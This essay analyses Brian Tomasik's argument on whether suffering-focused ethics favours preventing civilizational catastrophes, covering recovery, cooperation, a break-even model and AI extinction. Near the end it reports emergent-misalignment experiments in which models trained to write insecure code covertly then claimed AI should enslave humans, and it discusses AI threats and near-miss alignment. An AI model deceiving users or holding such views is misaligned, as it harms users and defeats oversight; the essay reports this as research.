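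These cases undermine the idea that collapse always makes people crueler, but Tomasik's argument depends on a different comparison. A reset leads to a worse AGI, on average, only if today's society is more humane and cooperative than the typical society that builds AGI. Sparta never came close to building it. If cruel and closed societies tend to stagnate, the ones that eventually build AGI may resemble ours. Tomasik concedes that peaceful conditions may be necessary for technological progress, and that a catastrophe would do less harm if they are.

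### Convergence or contingency

The case for convergence comes partly from *Why Nations Fail* (2012), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that lasting innovation requires inclusive institutions, which give many people a share in government. Extractive institutions, through which a small group exploits everyone else, can produce growth only in economies far behind the best existing technology. Tomasik infers that inclusive societies would tend to control the long-run future. He also expects more intelligent people to be better at finding compromises that benefit everyone.

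But a society rebuilding from ruins would be far behind the best technology ever achieved, and could spend centuries copying machines described in old books. By Acemoglu and Robinson's own account, a dictatorship can manage that kind of growth. The society would need inclusive institutions only when it reached the limits of the old knowledge. If the old civilization had come close to AGI before it fell, and the records survived, very little innovation might remain. Tomasik's example of a technologically advanced non-democracy is present-day China.

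Tomasik gives several reasons to think that history could also turn out differently. Without institutions to enforce agreements, even very intelligent people may be unable to compromise. People who value compromise for its own sake have more to gain from it, which changes the bargaining. Where several stable outcomes are possible, shared expectations can determine which one people reach. He also thinks individuals have mattered. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov helped avert an accidental nuclear war, and mass protests in 1982 contributed to Ronald Reagan's move from a hawkish nuclear policy to a more conciliatory one.

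He suggests multiplying the expected effects of our actions by the chance that those actions decide whether compromise averts an AGI race. He puts this chance "definitely above 33%" and says a realistic figure should be higher. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a disaster would cut the chance of a deal from 60% to 40% if everything depended on present choices. Multiplying by one third reduces the expected loss from 20 percentage points to about 7.

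Tomasik does not derive the 33% figure, which applies better to the coming decades than to a society rebuilt over thousands of years. The longer recovery takes, the harder it is to trace whether a distant negotiation succeeds or fails to anything people do now. His contingency argument is therefore stronger for disasters that leave today's states in place. After a complete collapse, contingency mainly makes the outcome unpredictable, and the result could be better or worse.

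MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that societies would converge on good values even in much more favorable conditions, with superintelligent AI to help people reflect. They argue that people agree on the value of health and wealth today partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once people are rich enough to pursue their ultimate aims, small differences in those aims could lead them to want very different things. If there are objective moral truths, people may find them too strange to act on, and if there are none, people who reflect on their values need not reach the same conclusions.

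They have more hope for trade between groups with different values, which is close to what Tomasik means by compromise. One group might turn the Milky Way into a familiar kind of utopia while another did as it liked with other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Such trade could fail if a few people held all the power, because nobody would bargain for most values. It could also go badly if one side threatened to create what the other most abhors. If bad outcomes count a hundred times as much as good ones, using 1% of all resources to carry out the worst such threats would make the future bad overall.

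The Forethought essay is about the period after advanced AI, not recovery from collapse, but its argument gives reason not to rely on convergence in either case. It also implies that dictatorship is the outcome to fear most from a reset, since a dictator would leave few parties to trade. Beckstead similarly argues that AI would be more dangerous if less thoughtful scientists developed it under an authoritarian regime in a violent world. He concedes that a setback might give people longer to prepare, but expects a catastrophe to disrupt social progress along with technology.

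### Whether scarcity or space travel would select for cooperation

Tomasik raises the possibility that a rebuilt society would be more democratic because survivors' descendants would have less oil and metal to fight over. Some political scientists believe in a "resource curse", in which large reserves of oil and other natural resources encourage authoritarian government and repression. Critics reply that the causation may run the other way, with authoritarian governments exploiting their resources faster, and some studies find a "resource blessing".

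Blanco and colleagues made nearly the opposite assumption. One person or a small group rules in all five of their scenarios with scarce resources, while everyone shares power in the five they classify as free of scarcity. These imagined futures prove nothing about politics, but they show how easy it is to imagine either outcome. The remaining coal might even make matters worse, because whoever controlled a few giant surface mines could control the recovery. The resource curse gives little reason to expect a rebuilt society to be either better or worse.

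Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who also works on reducing suffering, objected more generally that survivors who recovered from near-extinction would have to stop fighting each other before they could colonize space. Those who succeeded might therefore be more peaceful or moral than people today. Tomasik replied that they could suppress infighting through authoritarian rule or through strong loyalty to their own group but not to outsiders, either of which would make a large project possible without making its leaders compassionate.

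The reply is persuasive on this point, since people already build armies and empires in both ways. The research on wartime violence also suggested that cooperation within a group need not extend to outsiders. Knutsson may still be right that colonizers would be peaceful among themselves, but they could still run vast numbers of suffering digital minds if those minds had no power to object.

### If another species took over

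Tomasik guesses that if humans died out but other animals survived, there would be about a 10% chance of another species colonizing space. This estimate excludes extinction caused by AGI, which he expects would probably colonize space itself.

There would be enough time for human-like intelligence to evolve again. Insects and bony fish appeared around 400 million years ago, and Earth may support life for another billion years, so even if only cockroaches survived, evolution would have longer than it took the first time. If mammals survived, the process could be much faster, and Hanson thinks another mammal might build a technological civilization within a few million years. About 35 million years ago, the ancestors of whales and dolphins rose from 0.5 to 2.1 on a measure of brain size relative to body size. Some of their descendants reached 4 to 5, compared with about 7 for humans.

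Tomasik still thinks a new species would be unlikely to develop an advanced civilization. Dinosaurs lived for at least 135 million years without developing one, and an intelligent sea animal would struggle to keep written records. He suspects that many of the steps between simple life and space travel are very improbable, and a new species would have to repeat some of them.

The values of a successor species are just as hard to predict. Successors like bonobos might be kinder than humans, while successors like chimpanzees or killer whales might be crueler. Tomasik leans towards crueler, because humans value compassion highly and a random species would probably care more about something else. If a successor had a 10% chance of colonizing space and would cause three times as much suffering as human colonizers, it would add 30% of the suffering expected if humans were certain to colonize space.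 It would have to cause ten times as much suffering as humans to cancel the whole reduction from humanity's absence.

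## What follows for extinction risk, cooperation work and AI

Tomasik initially concluded that even a strict negative utilitarian might oppose catastrophes. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he found it plausible that the damage they do to compromise outweighs their effect on the chance of space colonization, though he admitted that the opposite could be true. By his July 2015 note, he had become less hopeful about this.

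### The 2015 reversal

His main reason was that some dangers, such as malicious biotechnology, have a notable chance of killing everyone relative to their chance of only causing mayhem and conflict. Survivors of a pandemic might build a worse future, but if nobody survives, humans will never colonize space. Preventing the pandemic therefore avoids that worse future but also keeps space colonization possible, which a negative utilitarian would count against it.

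The 2008 survey that Tomasik cited gives a rough idea of the ratio. Dividing its median estimate for extinction by its median for more than a billion deaths gives 50% for nanotechnology weapons, 20% for the biggest engineered pandemic, 10% for nuclear war and 1% for a natural pandemic. The 2022 forecasting tournament, which counted catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, implies a ratio for nuclear war of about 7% based on nuclear experts' forecasts and 2% based on superforecasters'. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the differences are large.

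These ratios support Tomasik's reversal better for engineered pandemics than for nuclear war. Nuclear war is also the disaster most likely to leave the countries that build AGI hating each other. Tomasik stopped supporting work on any non-AGI extinction risk, which goes further than his stated reason requires.

### A break-even point

Lukas Gloor, who helped set out the concept of s-risks, took up the same problem in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, last updated in 2021. He calls a moral view downside-focused if in practice it prioritizes making bad outcomes less likely. Someone with such a view, he argues, should ask how likely a catastrophe is to delay space colonization rather than prevent it, and how a rebuilt civilization would compare with the present one. Even a delay of thousands of years hardly matters in itself, because galaxies last for billions.

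A simple model, which neither Gloor nor Tomasik uses, combines the two answers. Let *p* be the chance that a catastrophe ends space colonization for good, and *k* the expected suffering after a recovery relative to today's path. Other species and suffering on Earth are left out. If expected suffering on today's path is 1, then after a catastrophe it is

(1 − *p*)*k*.

Prevention reduces expected suffering only if this is more than 1, so *k* has to exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

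Gloor guesses that 80% to 93% of large biological or nuclear catastrophes would merely delay colonization. He had not studied the matter in detail and relied on conversations with people who had, especially at the Future of Humanity Institute. His guess implies that *p* is between 7% and 20%, so *k* must exceed about 1.08 if *p* is 7% and 1.25 if *p* is 20%.

Suppose that an AGI race doubles expected suffering, and that a catastrophe raises the chance of a race from 50% to 70%. If expected suffering is 1 in a cautious future, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 on today's path and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7 for a recovered civilization. The ratio of the second to the first, *k*, is about 1.13. Preventing a catastrophe then reduces expected suffering if *p* is below about 12% and increases it if *p* is higher. For example, expected suffering after a catastrophe is 1.05 times that of today's path if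 *p* is 7%, and 0.91 times if *p* is 20%.

Tomasik guesses that a race could make the future 10% to 1000% worse. For values in that range, the table gives the highest *p* at which prevention still reduces suffering.

| How much worse a race makes the future | Chance of a race rises from 50% to 70% | Chance of a race rises from 80% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 12% | 5% |
| 1000% | 25% | 10% |

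The last column describes a world where companies or states will probably race anyway, so a catastrophe has less cooperation left to destroy. If a race doubles suffering there, prevention fails the test even at Gloor's lowest value for *p*. Assuming a worse race strengthens the case for prevention only up to a point, because it also makes today's path worse. If a catastrophe raises the chance of a race from 50% to 70%, *k* cannot exceed 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and the break-even *p* stays below 29%. A crueler society after a collapse would raise *k* further, and a kinder one would lower it.

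Gloor infers that preventing all biological and nuclear catastrophes would make colonization 10% to 20% more likely. But his guess applies to cases in which a catastrophe occurs, so the inference holds only if one would otherwise be certain. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, prevention makes colonization at most about 2 percentage points more likely. The expected harm from a worse recovery shrinks in the same proportion, so the break-even point stays the same, but both effects are much smaller.

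### Where others come down

Gloor thinks a rebuilt civilization would more likely than not be worse, but he tentatively concludes that the gains in stability and values from preventing a catastrophe do not make up for the greater chance of space colonization. He calls most work on non-AI extinction risks unpromising for downside-focused views and says some of it may do harm.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), reach a more favorable verdict, mostly from moral views that also value happy lives. They roughly estimate that preventing global catastrophes has about half the long-run benefit of preventing extinction. Someone who welcomes colonization can add the two benefits together, but a negative utilitarian has to weigh the benefit of preventing catastrophes against the harm of preventing extinction. Half is not enough to offset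 that harm, although an estimate made for one kind of moral view applies only loosely to another. Even from the most skeptical moral view they consider, they call targeted work on extinction risk "somewhat unexciting or neutral", which is milder than Gloor's verdict.

They reach this conclusion partly by supposing that future people might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere in the universe. They assume a 20% chance that there is something out there to help, and that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on reducing its suffering. They also assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on aims we would endorse as on directly opposed ones. Of the total spent on both kinds of aim, about 5% would then go to reducing suffering (20% × 25% × 39/40) and 2.5% to creating it.

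Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote a critique of their essay, accepts the other guesses but thinks the ratio of 40 to 1 should be 10 to 1 at most. The agents who spread furthest will probably favor existence for its own sake, and may think it kind to fill the universe with life. With his ratio, 4.5% of the resources would reduce suffering and 10% would create it. The two amounts would be equal at a ratio of about 21 to 1. Nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between 10 and 40.

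Suffering on Earth, which the break-even model leaves out, raises a similar dispute. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote the philosopher David Pearce, who argues that only humans or their successors could end the cruelties of nature. DiGiovanni replies that people seem unlikely to do so by default and might spread wildlife instead. If they had a one-in-a-million chance of filling a million Earth-sized planets with wild animals, or of simulating that many such planets, this would add about one Earth's worth of expected suffering.

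Another argument for survival is that wiser descendants could decide whether to colonize space. Gloor objects that this helps only if careful, compassionate people control the future, and they would avoid most of the worst outcomes anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz largely agree. In their hypothetical example, someone with a downside-focused view rates a future under indifferent rulers at −100 and one under good rulers at −10. Good rulers who shared that view could call off colonization, which would raise their future's score to 0, but indifferent rulers would not. If both kinds of rulers are equally likely, the average improves only from −55 to −50.

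DiGiovanni comes closer to Tomasik's original position on survivable catastrophes. He is unsure whether a loss of social progress would outweigh a lower chance of colonization, but he thinks preventing the catastrophes that would most damage global cooperation could be promising. He warns against using this as an argument for work on preventing extinction in general, because the projects that best prevent extinction are unlikely to be the best at preventing survivable disasters. His approach accounts for the differences between nuclear war and engineered pandemics better than Tomasik's blanket withdrawal does.

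Tomasik commented on drafts of Gloor's essay and of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's, but neither essay replies directly to his argument. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote his 2015 note alongside passages from Gloor and Pearce to show that suffering-focused writers find the value of extinction work unclear. In another note, they discuss his separate worry that future altruists might increase suffering in fundamental physics. Gloor's notes refer readers to Tomasik only on the prospects for utopia.

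### Why nobody should support a catastrophe

Tomasik holds that people must never support catastrophes, even if they conclude that catastrophes would improve the far future. He stated this rule in the original essay and kept it after 2015. He withdrew his support from prevention by putting his effort elsewhere, and wrote that negative utilitarians should probably still oppose catastrophes whenever doing so takes very few resources.

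Tomasik argues that a great many people care deeply about preventing such disasters, and that working against these people would be ineffective, and unwise by any reasonable rule for getting along in society. He thinks suffering reducers should look for improvements that everyone can accept. This follows from his account of compromise, in which a small group depends on others being willing to make concessions.

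Gloor thinks welcoming extinction would be wrong regardless of strategy, because morality includes duties to respect other people's life goals as well as concern for suffering. DiGiovanni adds that violence would disgrace the cause of reducing suffering, and that attempts to raise extinction risk could also cause survivable catastrophes. Gloor guesses that civilization would recover from most large disasters, quite possibly in a worse state. The immediate deaths and suffering would be certain, while the supposed benefit depends on values of *p* and *k* that nobody can estimate with any confidence.

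### Working on cooperation directly

Even before his reversal, Tomasik doubted that preventing catastrophes was the best use of a suffering reducer's time. He preferred direct work on AGI cooperation, which addresses the danger itself. He thought this work attracted less money because it seemed fringe and produced few visible results. He also preferred work on global governance and international cooperation, because it relies on fewer uncertain steps to reach the goal.

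Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe and *p* is 7%. On the earlier figures, eliminating that chance would lower expected suffering by about 0.008, on the scale where a cautious future scores 1. Lowering the chance of a race on today's path from 50% to 49% would lower it by 0.01. If *p* were 20%, eliminating the chance of a catastrophe would raise expected suffering by 0.014, while reducing the chance of a race would still lower it.

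Global governance is still partly subject to the trade-off, because a more peaceful world is also less likely to destroy itself before it can colonize space. Agreements specifically about AGI have less of this side effect. Tomasik's point about funding is weaker now that AI safety has government institutes and is also worked on inside the leading companies. Gloor nevertheless recommends AI policy very highly to people suited to it, because people with almost any moral view have reason to want careful development without an arms race.

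### Shelters, space colonies and food

Tomasik's case for preventing catastrophes never extended to disaster shelters or space colonies. They would do nothing to avert the anarchy and conflict that follow a catastrophe, but they would help humans survive to colonize space. They might also make disasters more likely by encouraging people to take greater risks. He allows rare exceptions for measures that also do a lot to keep society stable during a lesser disaster.

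In the example where *k* is 1.13, a shelter program that cut *p* from 20% to 10% would raise expected suffering after a catastrophe from 0.91 to 1.02. To offset this increase, the program would also have to lower *k* to about 1.01, which would mean the rebuilt civilization was almost as cooperative as today's.

Gloor agrees that making recovery more likely would be bad if it had no other effect, but he thinks real projects usually have other effects. Alternate foods, which people could produce if ordinary farming failed, might only speed up a recovery that would have happened anyway. They could also let survivors rebuild from less desperate conditions, which might be safer. A commenter on his essay argued that their main benefit would be to stop civilization from collapsing. If so, they belong with the measures for social stability that Tomasik was willing to consider.

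The duty to cooperate with others also supports preventing catastrophes more strongly than helping civilization recover from them. As Gloor points out, prevention protects people's own lives and families, whereas a recovery generations later mainly matters to those who care about the distant future for its own sake.

### Extinction caused by AI

Tomasik exempted AGI from his reversal because most AGIs that wiped out humanity would probably colonize space themselves. In the break-even model, *p* would be close to zero. Preventing such an extinction changes who colonizes space, so the value of preventing it depends on whether humans or the AGI would cause more suffering.

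Gloor expects an AI without compassion to create suffering subroutines or simulated minds whenever this helps its goals even slightly. An AI that cared about suffering would accept somewhat less efficient designs to avoid this. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think nearly all moral views would prefer colonizers with human-inspired values. DiGiovanni very tentatively leans the other way and finds it plausible that uncontrolled AIs would cause slightly less suffering than humans.

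One reason for doubt is that alignment, the effort to give AI the goals its makers intend, could almost succeed. An AI with random goals has no particular interest in sentient life, but one that misunderstood an instruction to create as many happy minds as possible might fill space with minds that suffer. An AI's makers might also give it a definition of suffering that ignored simple digital minds, or they might have cruel values and succeed in passing them on. Even a perfectly aligned AI could face a rival that threatened to create whatever humans most abhor unless the aligned AI gave up its resources.

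Gloor calls these outcomes near misses and thinks the worst of them could contain more suffering than a typical s-risk. He thinks alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to such dangers, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them. He argues that early systems should not try to capture human values completely. Developers could first build AI that people can correct, or a limited system that keeps the world stable while they work out what to do next. Tomasik's exemption for AGI therefore supports safety work that takes care to avoid near misses more than it supports efforts to keep humans in control by any means.

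### What suffering-focused groups work on now

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which hosts Tomasik's essay, now concentrates on advanced AI. In its *2025 Plans*, it made working relationships with AI companies, safety researchers and government AI safety institutes its main focus for the year. Its two main research programs concern malicious tendencies in AI models and conflict between AI systems, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

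The first program grew out of experiments on "emergent misalignment". Researchers trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then behaved badly on unrelated questions, with some asserting that AI should enslave humans. In follow-up work listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, some models gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. The center has since decided to concentrate on malevolent personas, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. This focus differs from Tomasik's original worry, which was mostly about competitors who cause suffering through haste.

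The second program, led by DiGiovanni, is closer to Tomasik's interest in compromise. It studies "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, two AIs might agree in advance that if their negotiations failed, they would divide the disputed resources as a war would have divided them, but without fighting. Either side might still refuse, perhaps because it feared that making failed negotiations less destructive would encourage the other to demand more. The center published a research agenda in April 2026 and ran an online course in August to train more people, because a shortage of researchers was holding the work back.

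The Center for Reducing Suffering, a separate nonprofit, has broader aims. Ajantaival's *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (2025) lists promoting concern for suffering, promoting cooperation, making AI safer in the worst cases, keeping malevolent people from power, and building a movement to do these things. He compares preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery whose outcomes include s-risks, and reducing s-risks to improving the tickets people already hold. Much like Tomasik, he recommends "non-extinctionist" work that people with many different values can support.

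Some researchers connected with these groups now question whether anyone can make such long-run comparisons. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), which also appears on the Center on Long-Term Risk research page, Sylvester Kollin, DiGiovanni and two colleagues explore the idea that people should set aside consequences when they have no idea which option would be better. They argue that this favors helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future. For Tomasik's question, it would mean leaving *p* and *k* out of the decision and preventing catastrophes to save the people they would kill.
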